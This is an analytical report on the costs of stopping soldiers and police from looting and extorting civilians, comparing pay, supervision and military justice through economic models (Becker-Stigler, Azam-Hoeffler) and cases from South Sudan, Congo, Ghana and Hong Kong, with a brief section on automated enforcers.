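# What it costs to stop soldiers and police from looting and extorting: pay, discipline and military justice compared with automated enforcers

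## Why soldiers and police prey on civilians, and the means rulers have to stop them

Predation is looting, extortion or violence that soldiers and police commit for their own gain and not on orders. It is an old problem of government because rulers send armed people to keep order or collect taxes among people who are usually unarmed. An enforcer is any soldier, police officer or other agent who uses or threatens force on a ruler's behalf. The ruler is whoever commands and pays the enforcers, whether a monarch, a government, a junta or a rebel leadership. Restraint is anything a ruler does to reduce predation by the ruler's own enforcers, mostly paying them, watching them and punishing the ones who get caught. Rulers might instead use machines to watch, fine or shoot people, since machines have no use for stolen goods, though the machines' owners could still profit from theft.

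South Sudan is a recent example of what happens when soldiers aren't paid. A 2018 peace agreement brought the government and its main armed opponents into a single administration, but their armies never properly merged and still live side by side in much of the country. By early 2025 many soldiers and officials had gone without pay for more than a year, and many of them were living off roadblocks, illegal gold mining, logging and charcoal, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on South Sudan* (2025). In December 2024 the country's governors resolved to remove all illegal checkpoints from the national roads and waterways. On 5 January government troops set out to dismantle those on roads held by opposition forces, and six days later the two armies exchanged fire at Bou Bridge, in Nagero County. The army blamed opposition soldiers for defending their roadblocks, while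 the opposition called the checkpoints a pretext for an attack. A similar clash over a checkpoint at Kunaya led to three days of military operations, during which many civilians fled and there was looting, though the panel does not say by whom.

The government's poverty explains only part of this. Damage to a pipeline had cut South Sudan's oil exports by about 70 percent, but the government was still selling roughly one cargo of crude a month, worth around $45 million. The monthly salary budget for all soldiers, police and civil servants was $11.8 million. The panel also notes that the government beat its revenue target in the previous financial year but still fell months behind on salaries.

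Police work gives the same soldiers other chances to extort civilians. Lasuba (2026), in *Rights advocate accuses WES army of taking over police duties*, reports allegations by a human rights lawyer, Godfrey Victor, about soldiers who had taken over arrests and investigations in Western Equatoria, the state that includes Nagero. Victor said soldiers there had detained some children over a theft and, when the children escaped, arrested two of the parents, held them for more than three weeks and demanded 4 million South Sudanese pounds from each. The state budgeted for 465,041 personnel in 2015, more than 85 percent of them in security work, according to an analysis by Emmanuelle Veuillet in allAfrica's *South Sudan* (2026). Dividing the 2024/25 salary budget of 53 billion pounds by that number gives about 114,000 pounds a head each month. By this very rough estimate, which combines figures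 from different years, the demand for each parent equals nearly three years of average state pay.

Soldiers and police also rob civilians when their chain of command breaks down. In February 2025, Congolese soldiers fleeing the front against the M23 rebels passed through the town of Lubero. Residents quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Congo army runaways loot and sow panic in North Kivu town* (2025) described gunfire and looting at the central market and in shops selling phones and clothes. The town's military administrator later blamed a group of undisciplined soldiers and said order had returned.

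### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the ruler's difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the ruler) hires an agent (the soldier or police officer) to do a job, but the agent has wants that the principal does not share, and the principal sees too little of the work to judge whether it is done well. A ruler wants order and revenue. A soldier may want those too, but also wants money, food, a phone, or revenge on the village that sheltered the fighters who killed a friend.

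A ruler mostly sees results, which can have several causes. A finance minister knows how much tax reached the treasury from a road but not how much traders handed over along the way. If the road yields little, the harvest may have failed, fighting may have kept traders at home, or the soldiers may have kept some of the money. The soldiers know which, but they have good reason not to tell. The ruler therefore faces a detection probability, p, which is the chance that an enforcer who preys on civilians is caught and punished. It might be fairly high in a capital city with newspapers and courts, but it is probably close to zero on a road in Nagero.

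All of this is also true of a dishonest cashier, but soldiers and police have guns, which let them frighten witnesses. Victor said the two parents in Western Equatoria got out after local intermediaries stepped in, but were warned that soldiers could arrest them again if they failed to pay. Guns also limit what the ruler can safely do, because an enforcer who faces punishment can desert, mutiny or shoot back. And the ruler rarely deals with soldiers directly, relying instead on generals, colonels and captains who have their own interests. A captain who takes a cut from the roadblock has no reason to report it.

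### Predation and violence that the ruler wants

Rulers sometimes order looting or are pleased with the result, although the principal-agent account assumes that they want it stopped. A government that pays and disciplines its soldiers well gets soldiers who follow orders, including any orders to burn villages.

In *Violence Against Civilians in Civil Wars*, the economists Azam and Hoeffler (2002) compare two explanations for why soldiers attack civilians. One is that soldiers loot to make up for low pay. The other is that armies use terror to drive civilians away, because guerrillas hide among them and depend on their help. More government money should reduce the harm to civilians if low pay is the cause, but could increase it if terror is a military tactic, because the government can afford more of it.

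Their working paper of the same title, Azam and Hoeffler (2001), sets out a model of the terror view in two stages. In the first stage the government decides how many raiders to send against civilians, and the rebel leadership decides how much of its population to keep in place given the damage the raiders will do. In the second stage each side decides how many troops to commit to battle. Both sides look ahead, so the way to solve the game is to begin with the battle. Rebels take up arms only if

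ψ × [y − γ(z + ω)] > ω / [δ(1 − φ)]

The left side is what the rebels can expect to win. It multiplies ψ, their chance of overthrowing the government if they fight, by the resources the government would have left. Those are its starting wealth y minus what it spent, at γ per unit, on raiders (z) and on the smallest force that can defend the capital (ω). The right side is the size of the force the rebels need. It grows with φ, the share of the population that has fled, and shrinks with δ, a measure of how well the rebels can mobilize people.

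Raiding helps the government by raising the rebels' cost of fighting and reducing what they can expect to win. It empties the villages, so the rebels need more fighters, and it uses up money they hoped to capture. An example with invented numbers sets y = 10, γ = 1.2, ω = 1, ψ = 0.5 and δ = 1. With no raids and nobody displaced, the rebels expect to win 4.4 at a cost of 1, so they fight. If the government spends on 5 units of raiders and half the population flees, the expected prize falls to 1.4 and the cost rises to 2, so they don't fight.

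The model has two possible outcomes. A pure fighting equilibrium, which is an ordinary war without raids, is always possible. In a pure terror equilibrium, the government raids just enough to make rebellion not worthwhile. This equilibrium exists only under some conditions, for instance where the land yields so little that the rebel leadership loses little by giving up its people. In it, a richer government drives out a larger share of the population. Azam and Hoeffler also show that a large enough shock, such as drought, mutiny, loss of discipline or a looting spree, can move a country from fighting to terror. A policy of terror could therefore begin with predation that nobody ordered.

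No measure of violence against civilians existed, so to test this they used the number of refugees from each of 22 African countries who were sheltering elsewhere in Africa from 1970 to 1999. In their main regression, with 462 observations, a year of war is associated with about 50,000 more refugees, and an extra point on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 with about 2,700 fewer. Foreign aid is the variable meant to distinguish the two theories. Each additional $100 million in aid, in 1995 prices, is associated with roughly 4,900 more refugees, as the terror view predicts. They concluded that donors who care more about civilians than about fighters should cut funding to governments at war.

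This regression is weak support for that conclusion. The aid result is significant only at the 10 percent level (p-value 0.076). When Azam and Hoeffler add exports of raw materials, on a smaller sample, the aid effect changes sign and loses significance. Higher exports are associated with more refugees, which they count in favor of the terror view because such exports finance African governments. But mines and timber also give unpaid soldiers something to steal, as in South Sudan, so the result could also fit the looting view.

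The paper has other problems. People flee looters as well as terror, and refugee counts leave out people who fled without crossing a border. The regression estimates a single effect of aid across years of war and peace, while the policy advice is about war. Ethiopia tops the paper's ranking of refugee outflows, with 2.4 million people in 1980, but is missing from its list of the 22 countries in the sample.

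The most important limitation for this report is Azam and Hoeffler's assumption that each side acts as if it strictly obeyed a single leader. That rules out the principal-agent problem, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much of the violence in a real war is predation. The paper does establish that expecting pay to stop soldiers from attacking civilians assumes one motive for the attacks, and that a government could have another.

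Even looting can be a ruler's deliberate policy. In *On Thugs and Heroes*, Azam (2004) suggests that some armed groups may plunder the people they claim to fight for because looting makes farming less rewarding, which lowers the wage needed to recruit farmers. Suppose a farmer can grow one unit of food, and soldiers from the farmer's own side take a share δ of it with probability q (a different δ from the one above). Farming then yields 1 − δq on average, so a warlord has to pay only that much to enlist a farmer. If raiders take half the crop from 40 percent of farms, the wage a recruit will accept falls from 1 to 0.8. A warlord who profits in this way has no wish to stop the looting, and it does not count as predation under the definition used here.

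The two kinds of violence are hard to tell apart, and one operation can involve both. Human Rights Watch's *South Sudan* (2026) reports that the army, the opposition and their allied militias all abused civilians in Nagero County during the fighting of 2025, and that much of the population fled. The terror view predicts an emptied county, but hungry soldiers could also have caused one. Better evidence would be who kept any looted goods, whether anyone gave an order, and what the commanders did when they found out. Pay and discipline are likely to reduce only the violence that the ruler did not want, and rulers sometimes have reasons to tolerate even that.

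### Pay, supervision and punishment

Pay and supply come first because hungry soldiers will take food where they can find it. A regular wage, with rations, fuel and medical care, removes the need to steal. A high enough wage also makes the job worth keeping, and how high it must be depends on the chance of getting caught. Rulers have to keep paying to prevent theft, and small sums per head add up quickly. According to ADF Magazine, the Congolese government failed to pay 18,000 soldiers a special combat allowance of $320 a month until it owed them $150 million, or about 26 months of the allowance. Mapal (2026) reports in *Public urge government to pay at least six months of salary arrears* that members of the public in South Sudan were asking the government in July 2026 to clear at least six months of arrears, after it had offered to clear one.

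Supervision raises p. It includes officers who stay with their men, inspectors, auditors, complaint offices and outside monitors. Supervisors draw salaries too, and the ruler needs enough of them to cover every road and barracks where an enforcer might be tempted. They also need watching. The UN panel describes illegal checkpoints as often critical to local commanders as well as to their soldiers, so another officer may only take another share. Supervision also depends on a chain of command that a single defeat can break, and it can vanish quickly, as it did in Lubero.

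Detecting abuse deters soldiers only if punishment follows. A ruler can dismiss an offender, dock pay, or send the case to a court-martial, a military court that tries members of the armed forces and can impose prison or, in some countries, death. This takes investigators, judges, lawyers, prisons and witnesses who dare to speak. Dismissing or imprisoning an offender also removes a soldier, often in the middle of a war, and someone has to recruit and train the replacement. Rulers are therefore strongly tempted not to punish. A United Nations report on eastern Congo found that retreating soldiers and allied militiamen committed widespread looting, sexual violence and killings during the M23 advance. The army then took back soldiers accused of serious violations, which further entrenched impunity. Threats lose their effect when nobody carries them out, so a ruler has to keep paying for trials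 even when discipline seems good.

These instruments depend on one another. The threat of dismissal hardly deters a soldier whose job pays nothing, and a harsh sentence deters little if p is near zero. The governors did not combine the instruments in December 2024, when they told the troops to clear the roadblocks but did nothing about the missing wages that kept soldiers there.

### Enforcers without appetites

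An automated enforcer is a machine or software system that watches, fines, blocks or uses force with little or no human decision in each case. Examples range from speed cameras that issue their own tickets to programs that freeze the bank accounts of people on a list and armed drones that pick their own targets. Such a system has no family to feed, no grudge against a village and no use for a bribe. If predation means taking things for one's own gain, the system has no motive for it, and the wages, supervisors and courts that a ruler needs for human enforcers might seem unnecessary.

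People still own automated enforcers, set their rules, repair them and handle the money they collect, and any of these people may be greedy. A police chief can program a camera to fine drivers who did nothing wrong and keep the proceeds. A faulty machine can also take money from people or hurt them without anyone intending it. Residual predation is the looting and extortion that continue after a ruler has paid to restrain soldiers and police or paid for machines. A fair comparison has to include both the residual predation and the running costs of each approach.

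Machines also do nothing to reduce violence that the ruler wants. Azam and Hoeffler assume perfect obedience, which poorly describes the soldiers who ran through Lubero but would describe a working automated enforcer much better. In their model, the obedient army is the one a government can use for terror.

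## How large a wage makes honesty worthwhile

An enforcer who takes bribes risks losing the job, so a ruler can keep enforcers honest by making the job worth more to them than the bribes. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) gives the standard method for calculating how much more. The method needs only four quantities, and most later economic models of corrupt officials build on it.

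Suppose an enforcer earns a monthly wage w and could earn v in the best job available elsewhere. Each month there is a chance to take a bribe b, or to collect the same amount from drivers at a roadblock. An enforcer who refuses earns w for certain. For one who accepts, there are two possibilities. With probability p the ruler finds out, and the enforcer loses both the bribe and the job and earns v elsewhere. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out, and the enforcer keeps w + b. An enforcer who cares only about average income is indifferent between honesty and theft when

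w = pv + (1 − p)(w + b)

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides leaves pw = pv + (1 − p)b. Dividing by p and moving v to the left gives

w − v = b(1 − p)/p

The left side is the wage premium, the gap between this wage and the enforcer's next best one. Economists call a wage that includes the premium an efficiency wage. The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds of getting away with taking a bribe, so the premium equals the bribe times those odds.

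Take an enforcer who could earn $100 a month elsewhere and $200 a month in bribes, and a ruler who employs 100,000 such people.

| Detection probability (p) | Odds of getting away with it | Monthly premium | Monthly wage | Premiums for 100,000 enforcers, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 to 1 | $800 | $900 | $960 million |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | $200 | $300 | $240 million |
| 0.8 | 1 to 4 | $50 | $150 | $60 million |

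A ruler can therefore pay smaller premiums if detection is more likely. Raising the chance of detection, p, from 0.2 to 0.5 saves $720 million a year in premiums, which is worthwhile if the extra inspectors and courts cost less than that. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 saves only another $180 million. To get honesty at the lowest total cost, a ruler should add supervision until the last dollar spent on it saves one dollar of pay.

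Pay cannot entirely replace detection. At p = 0.01, which may be too high for a remote road in a war zone, the premium is $19,800 a month, or nearly $24 billion a year for the whole force. At p = 0 no wage is high enough, because an enforcer who runs no risk can keep both the wage and the bribe. When p is close to 1, hardly any premium is needed. Higher pay should make the most difference somewhere in between, which matters for anyone testing the theory on real officials.

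The formula also treats each month separately, but a dismissed enforcer loses the premiums of later months too. Someone who expects to serve for years will therefore stay honest for a much smaller monthly premium than the table shows. That smaller premium is often not enough in war, when enforcers can't count on serving that long.

### Selling the job

Becker and Stigler proposed that the ruler could recover the premium by selling the job for a fee of the same amount, as Olken explains in *Corruption Lecture*. A recruit who pays $800 at the start and then earns $900 is left with $100, the same as in any other job. Dismissal is still a loss, because the recruit has already paid the fee. A bond works similarly, but the recruit deposits the money and gets it back after honest service.

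If this worked, the ruler would need almost no inspectors. Because auditing costs the ruler money and raising the fee does not, the ruler could let p fall almost to zero and raise the fee to match. At p = 0.01, each recruit would pay $19,800, more than 16 years of outside wages.

But the ruler could then make $19,800 by dismissing an honest enforcer before payday. Olken gives this as the reason the best p is not zero in practice. Recruits can also see the danger, so few would hand over the money.

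*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) examines the same problem in private firms. If large bonds were practical, firms would spend almost nothing on monitoring their staff. In fact, about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and businesses were spending roughly $12 billion a year on security. Even if forfeited bonds went to charity, an employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to make a worker accept lower pay or worse conditions. Workers also have little cash, but that doesn't explain why firms rarely ask for even a small bond.

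Dickens and colleagues doubted that dishonest employers were the main obstacle to bonds. If they were, large firms with reputations to protect should be able to demand bigger bonds and so pay less on balance, but large firms pay more. The researchers thought it mattered more that courts refuse to enforce penalties far above the damage done, and especially that harsh terms hurt morale because honest workers resent them.

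Rulers are probably less able than these firms to convince recruits that a deposit is safe, because a company that seizes deposits can be taken to court, while a junta may control the courts. The South Sudanese government, with its record of unpaid salaries, would have trouble persuading anyone to hand over a deposit. Delaying part of the pay until the end of service has the same weakness. As Dickens and colleagues point out, an efficiency wage under a fixed-term contract requires a large final payment, and the employer has a strong incentive to find fault with the worker just before it is due.

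### Why a force can stay honest or stay corrupt

So far we have treated p as the ruler's choice, but it also depends on the other enforcers. An honest colleague might report a thief, while a corrupt one is more likely to want a share.

Olken shows the effect by fixing the wage and setting p = 1 − c, where c is the share of the force that is corrupt. The odds of getting away with it become c/(1 − c), and an enforcer steals if

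w − v < bc/(1 − c)

With a premium of $200 and a bribe of $200, honesty and theft pay equally when half the force is corrupt. If less than half is corrupt, theft doesn't pay, so some of the thieves stop, which makes theft riskier for the rest. If more than half is corrupt, honest enforcers start to steal, which makes theft safer for everyone else. The same wage can therefore lead to an entirely honest force or an entirely corrupt one, depending on how much of the force is corrupt at the start. Raising the premium to $800 moves the tipping point to 80 percent, and cutting it to $50 moves it to 20 percent.

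A temporary change can therefore have permanent effects. Suppose 60 percent of a force is corrupt and the premium is $200, so that corruption is spreading. A premium of $400 moves the tipping point to about 67 percent, and corruption begins to shrink. Once fewer than half the force is corrupt, the ruler can go back to paying $200. A few months without wages could likewise push an honest force past the tipping point, and paying the old wage again would not make it honest again. When everyone is corrupt, p is zero, and no pay rise works unless outsiders do some of the watching.

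The assumption that p = 1 − c is extreme, since even a single thief in an honest army might escape notice. But other factors can also produce two stable outcomes. Olken mentions who punishes the punishers and what kind of people a corrupt service attracts.

### The wage that suits the treasury

A ruler may not want to pay for honesty if it costs more than it brings in. Besley and McLaren (1993), in *Taxes and Bribery*, compared how much revenue three ways of paying tax inspectors would leave after administrative costs. They assumed that some people never take bribes, that others do whenever they gain from it, and that the government cannot tell them apart.

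The reservation wage equals what an inspector could earn elsewhere, and attracts both honest and dishonest people. The efficiency wage is high enough to keep even dishonest inspectors from taking bribes. The capitulation wage is lower than the reservation wage, and the government knows that only people who intend to take bribes will accept it.

A simplified version with the example's numbers shows when each wage is best. Suppose p is 0.2 and half of all potential recruits are dishonest. Dishonest enforcers let taxpayers off in return for $200, and the treasury recovers the tax only when it catches them. The efficiency wage is $900 and the reservation wage is $100. The capitulation wage can be zero, because $200 in bribes is enough to attract dishonest people even with that chance of being caught. The table shows the treasury's monthly revenue per enforcer after wages.

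| Tax due per enforcer | Efficiency wage ($900) | Reservation wage ($100) | Capitulation wage ($0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $220 | −$680 | $32 | $44 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $500 | $200 |
| $3,000 | $2,100 | $1,700 | $600 |

Capitulation is best for the treasury if less than $250 of tax is due per enforcer, and the efficiency wage is best above $2,000. In between, the treasury does best by paying the ordinary wage and tolerating bribe-taking by half the force. If 90 percent of recruits are dishonest, the ordinary wage is never the best choice, because it attracts so few honest people. Capitulation is then best up to $1,125, and the efficiency wage is best above that.

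These results depend heavily on the assumption that the bribe stays at $200 however much tax is due. If the bribe were half the tax, the premium at p = 0.2 would be twice the tax it protected, so the efficiency wage would never be worth paying.

Besley and McLaren took the chance of detection, p, as given. Wadho (2012), in *Steal If You Need. Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring*, let the government choose how much to audit and pay for it out of revenue. More auditing catches more inspectors. It also reduces the bribe taxpayers will pay, because in this model they never offer more than the tax they expect to save. The wage that deters bribery is therefore proportional to (1 − p)²/p instead of (1 − p)/p. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts that wage by 84 percent, compared with 75 percent for the premium in the simpler formula.

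The government can keep inspectors honest by paying the ordinary wage and auditing heavily, or by paying more and auditing less. It can also tolerate bribery, paying a low "capitulation wage" and not auditing at all. Wadho finds that tolerating bribery brings in the most revenue when audits are expensive, because dishonest people will accept a wage reduced by the bribes they expect. The treasury loses tax but saves almost as much on wages, so its net loss is only what the inspectors spend on hiding their bribes. If half the tax goes missing and inspectors spend a fifth of their bribes on concealment, the loss is 10 percent of revenue. Enforcing honesty through audits at the ordinary wage is then worse if the audits cost more than that.

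The capitulation wage can be negative if expected bribes exceed the outside wage. Wadho compares this to tax farming in ancient Rome, where private collectors paid in advance for the right to collect a province's taxes. Tax farming resembles Becker and Stigler's sale of jobs, but the buyer gets a license to take money from the public instead of a high wage worth keeping.

The two models give opposite results for dishonest societies. Besley and McLaren found that the efficiency wage brings in the most revenue when dishonesty is high. In Wadho's model, the efficiency wage becomes less useful as dishonesty rises, because more dishonest taxpayers offer more bribes and officials must be paid more to stay honest. A larger tax base also increases bribes, which favors giving up on the efficiency wage.

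A more recent model, in *Bribes and Bureaucracy Size* (Caserta, Ferrante and Reito, 2022), has no wage premium. The government pays officials in advance and punishes those it catches taking bribes with a penalty other than loss of pay. If many people are dishonest, the government pays as little as possible, monitors very little and hires only bribe takers. If fewer are dishonest, it pays the ordinary wage and monitors enough to stop bribery. If fewer still are dishonest, it pays the ordinary wage and lets dishonest officials take bribes, because there are too few of them to justify the cost of stopping them.

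All three models use government revenue as the measure of success, so they are a poor guide to what civilians suffer. Most soldiers collect no taxes, so their looting costs the treasury little directly, and a ruler who looks only at the budget may well prefer not to pay them. The unpaid soldiers living off South Sudan's roadblocks were on something close to a capitulation wage, although the government still owed them salaries and many had presumably joined expecting to be paid.

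### Bribes from the guilty and extortion from the innocent

The premium formula treats $200 from a smuggler the same as $200 from an innocent farmer. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, show why the difference matters. They define bribery as an offender paying an enforcer not to report a real offense, extortion as an innocent person paying to avoid a false accusation, and framing as an enforcer making a false accusation.

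Bribes weaken the law by making it cheaper to break, and extortion from innocent people weakens it by making it more expensive to obey. In their example, the fine for an offense is $10,000 and enforcers catch 11 percent of offenders, so breaking the law costs $1,100 on average. If enforcers can get 70 percent of the fine as a bribe, that average falls to $770. Innocent people have a 3.3 percent chance of ending up in a position where an enforcer could frame them, and they also pay $7,000 when that happens, which costs them $231 on average. Obeying the law then saves a person only $539, less than half of what it saved before.

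A reward for each offender reported makes bribes less attractive, but it also makes false reports more profitable. If the example also includes some investigation of corrupt enforcers, stopping bribery completely would take a reward of $8,000, but any reward above $638 makes framing innocent people profitable. The best policy in that case is to pay $638 and accept some bribery. In another example, with rarer framing and smaller bribes, the best reward is $9,600, which stops bribery, but enforcers still extort $9,386 at a time from innocent people.

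Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that the state should punish framing but not extortion. Punishing extortion may lead enforcers to frame people instead, which is worse for the victims. They assume that framing takes no effort and that victims know which enforcers would carry out the threat, and they accept that punishing extortion could make sense if either assumption is wrong.

It applies even less well to soldiers. Soldiers at a roadblock often threaten people with a beating or a cell, and they need no reward from the state to carry out the threat. But their broader point still holds. A ruler who punishes soldiers for taking money but ignores illegal detentions leaves them able to extort people by threatening to detain them.

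Detection also differs, because a smuggler who pays a bribe has broken the law and has good reason to keep quiet, while an innocent victim of extortion has good reason to complain. Where victims can complain safely, the chance of detection, p, should therefore be higher for extortion, and the wage premium lower. That advantage disappears where soldiers can frighten their victims out of complaining.

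Polinsky and Shavell see higher wages as a way to give enforcers more to lose, particularly where detection is expensive. The extra pay is partly a transfer from taxpayers to enforcers, so not all of it is a loss to society. The loss comes from the way the additional taxes distort people's behavior.

### Soldiers at war

The threat of dismissal works best on someone with a long career ahead. Let T be the number of months, including the current one, that an enforcer can expect to stay in the job. If the risk of leaving is the same every month, the condition becomes

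T × (w − v) = b(1 − p)/p

so the monthly premium is the earlier figure divided by T. In the example with p = 0.2, an enforcer who expects to serve 50 months needs a premium of only $16 a month, which comes to $19 million a year for 100,000 people. One who expects to last five months needs $160, and one who expects this month to be the last needs the full $800. A police force with secure careers might therefore afford honesty fairly easily. An army whose soldiers expect to die, desert or lose the war would have to pay many times more for it.

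Dismissal may not be a punishment. The outside wage v should include everything that is better about life elsewhere, which for a soldier at the front includes a better chance of staying alive. A soldier who would happily go home for less money has little reason to fear losing the job.

A looter may get one chance at a market or a gold mine rather than a steady $200 a month. If the haul is worth $5,000 and p is 0.2, the job has to be worth $20,000 more than the alternative over the soldier's remaining service. That is $400 a month for someone expecting to serve 50 months and $4,000 a month for someone expecting to serve five. Caserta and colleagues leave dismissal out of their model for a related reason. Once an official has taken the only bribe on offer, the threat of dismissal has no further effect.

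War also makes offenders harder to catch. Witnesses flee, as much of the population of Nagero County did in 2025, and the officers who should investigate are busy or gone. Suppose p falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and soldiers' expected service falls from 50 months to five. With a bribe of $200, the necessary premium rises from $4 a month to $160, at a time when the ruler is probably short of money. If many soldiers loot together, p may fall even further, because nobody is left to report them.

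A ruler can make up some of the difference by adding a punishment to dismissal. If F is how much a soldier would pay to avoid it, the condition is

T × (w − v) + F = b(1 − p)/p

For the $5,000 haul, a premium of $160 a month for five months is worth only $800, so the punishment has to be as bad for the soldier as losing the other $19,200. A long prison sentence could easily be that bad in peacetime, but it may deter very little in a losing war.

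## What happened when police and officials were paid more

For about a thousand years, rulers have raised officials' salaries to make them honest. Wang Anshi, a chief minister of China in the 1070s, raised them to stop the embezzlement of state funds. In 1868 the governor of Hong Kong opposed a raise for the police, predicting that officers would accept the higher pay and keep taking bribes. Under Becker and Stigler's formula, higher pay can work or fail, because a wage premium deters theft only if an enforcer who steals might lose it.

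*Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) recounts this history and lists the modern research, including 29 studies that used data to test the link between pay and corruption. The table counts those studies by what they found when pay was higher. "Mixed" means the result depended on circumstances.

| Kind of study | Less corruption | No effect | Mixed | More corruption |
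|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Data from one country | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Comparisons between countries | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The comparisons between countries are the least informative. Twelve of the 13 rely on ratings of how corrupt each country seems, and they use national averages for pay. It is also hard to tell whether low pay causes corruption or results from it. A corrupt government may collect too little tax to pay its staff well, or it may deliberately pay a capitulation wage, which is so low that only people willing to take bribes accept the job. Researchers disagree about what some of these studies found. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, 2015) cites a 2001 study by Van Rijckeghem and Weder as evidence that better-paid civil services are less corrupt, while Bris and colleagues list it under "no effect".

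Experiments are much better at showing cause and effect. In one, Armantier and Boly hired people in Burkina Faso to grade exams, and the graders on higher wages were less likely to accept a bribe. But the five experiments had between 24 and 247 participants each, and none had a career at stake, carried a gun or had a commander who wanted a share of the bribes. The most useful evidence for a ruler comes from real officials whose pay or supervision changed.

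### Ghana doubles police pay

On 1 July 2010 Ghana moved its police onto a new public pay scale, which doubled their salaries and added to a fast-growing government wage bill. The police had long been the worst-paid public employees, and the government also hoped the raise would reduce bribe-taking on the roads. Teachers, prison officers and doctors got no comparable increase, and many of them protested or threatened to strike. Customs officers, who stop trucks on the same roads as the police, also got no such raise, so Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang could compare the two groups.

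The data came from a project by USAID, the American aid agency, that gave forms to truck drivers on the nearly 1,000-kilometer route between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. At each stop, drivers wrote down what kind of official had stopped them, how long the stop took and how much they paid. Between 2006 and 2012, drivers on 2,147 trips recorded 47,383 stops, about three quarters of them in Ghana.

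Traffic, inflation or a change of government could also affect police bribes, so Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in customs bribes from the change in police bribes over the same period. Suppose the average police bribe rises from 400 to 450 francs while the average customs bribe falls from 600 to 530. The estimated effect of the raise is then an increase of 120 francs. This estimate is right only if both averages would have changed by the same amount without the raise. A second version adds officials in Burkina Faso, whose pay did not change, and compares stops within a single truck's journey. This removes the effect of anything particular to the truck, such as a broken headlight that attracts the police.

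The raise appears to have made police extortion worse. Relative to customs officers, the police spent 19 percent longer on each stop, or about 1.6 minutes, and took 25 to 28 percent more money. The increase in money was only about 25 cents, because the average bribe in Ghana was just under a dollar. The comparison with Burkina Faso shows a somewhat larger increase in bribes and a similar but less certain increase in delay.

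The police also let more trucks go without paying, taking nothing at 19 percent of their stops after the raise, up from 10 percent before it. But they stopped each truck more often, adding about 0.7 stops per trip to an average of 8.5. The number of bribes a driver paid to the police on each trip therefore hardly changed, and the total cost went up.

The study included only trucks with their papers in order, which an expert checked before handing the driver a form. Only about a third of long-haul trucks on the road met that standard, and the rest probably paid more. Drivers with valid papers have less to hide, so the payments in the sample were mostly extortion from innocent people, which is closer to what soldiers do at a roadblock than a smuggler's bribe is. But the study didn't measure how the raise affected the other two thirds of trucks, where officers had real offenses to overlook.

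There are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang treat the length of a stop as a measure of how hard the officer tried to get a bribe, but a driver who had heard about the raise might also have argued for longer. Customs bribes fell after July 2010, so part of the measured increase may only mean that police bribes fell less. Customs bribes were also falling faster than police bribes from 2008 until the raise, by about 224 CFA francs a year compared with about 175. Two more years of these trends would have increased police bribes relative to customs bribes by about 100 francs even without the raise, which is most of the measured effect of roughly 120 francs.

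Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang advise some caution about the bribe amounts. They repeated the analysis using only trips from July 2009 to the end of 2011, because the two groups followed more similar trends in the year before the raise. The police still took about 119 francs more per stop, although the extra delay shrank to 0.8 minutes. They also tested an imaginary raise in July 2009 and found no effect. Even if the older trend explains the whole increase, there is no sign that doubling police salaries reduced what officers took from drivers.

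Becker and Stigler's formula can explain why a raise has no effect, since pay makes no difference when p is zero, but it cannot explain why a raise increases bribery. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang explain the increase by arguing that people judge their income against a target and dislike falling short of it more than they enjoy exceeding it. Suppose an officer can extract r dollars with each unit of effort. While the officer's total income is below the target, each unit feels worth λr, where λ is greater than 1. Above the target it feels worth only r, so the officer may stop making the effort.

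In this model, a raise reduces bribe-taking if the officer's income target stays the same, but can increase it if the target rises by more than the salary. An officer with a salary of $200 and a target of $300 needs to collect $100 in bribes on the road. If the salary doubles to $400 and the target doubles to $600, the officer needs $200. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang credit the idea to a taxi driver in Accra named Kofi, who told them that the raise had made police officers more important people, so they now needed the income of important people.

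This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the officers' targets. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang also consider whether relatives might have demanded more from officers with bigger salaries, but the data could not test this directly. They do report that the government raised pay without a matching increase in the enforcement of anti-corruption laws. Officers still faced some small risk, as they mention anecdotes of drivers with valid papers getting an officer fired for extortion.

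### Hong Kong under strict enforcement

Hong Kong is the opposite case, because it had strict enforcement throughout the period that Bris and colleagues study. Enforcement had not always been strict. By the early 1970s large syndicates were organizing corruption, which a local saying compared to a bus that you could board or run alongside but should never stand in front of. In 1973 a senior police officer named Peter Godber fled to London while under investigation. He had deposited five times as much in the bank as he had earned in 20 years of service. In 1974 the government responded by creating the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), which took over corruption investigations from the police. The ICAC could also use a 1971 law that let courts convict officials who could not explain their wealth.

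Bris and colleagues collected records on 90 government departments from 1974 to 2019, covering 41,540 complaints, 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions. They calculated each department's average salary by dividing its spending on pay by its number of staff, then tested whether departments that raised their average salary had fewer cases later. The departments were all in one city, so they had the same laws, courts and investigators. To allow for some jobs offering more temptation than others, as a housing inspector's does compared with a weather forecaster's, they also counted how often the ICAC had studied each department for weak points.

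A 10 percent increase in average pay, spread over two years, was associated with 10 to 18 percent fewer convictions about three years later, and 2 percent fewer prosecutions. The analysis used that delay because about 70 percent of cases took three years to go from the first corrupt act to court. Based on the total bribes mentioned in ICAC press releases, a 10 percent increase in pay was also associated with a 4 to 5 percent drop in the money a department's staff took or asked for.

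If better pay made officials more honest, prosecutions and convictions should fall by similar amounts, so the difference between them is odd. Perhaps better-paid officials are harder to convict. Or the percentages may be unreliable, since the average department outside the police had only about six convictions in the whole period.

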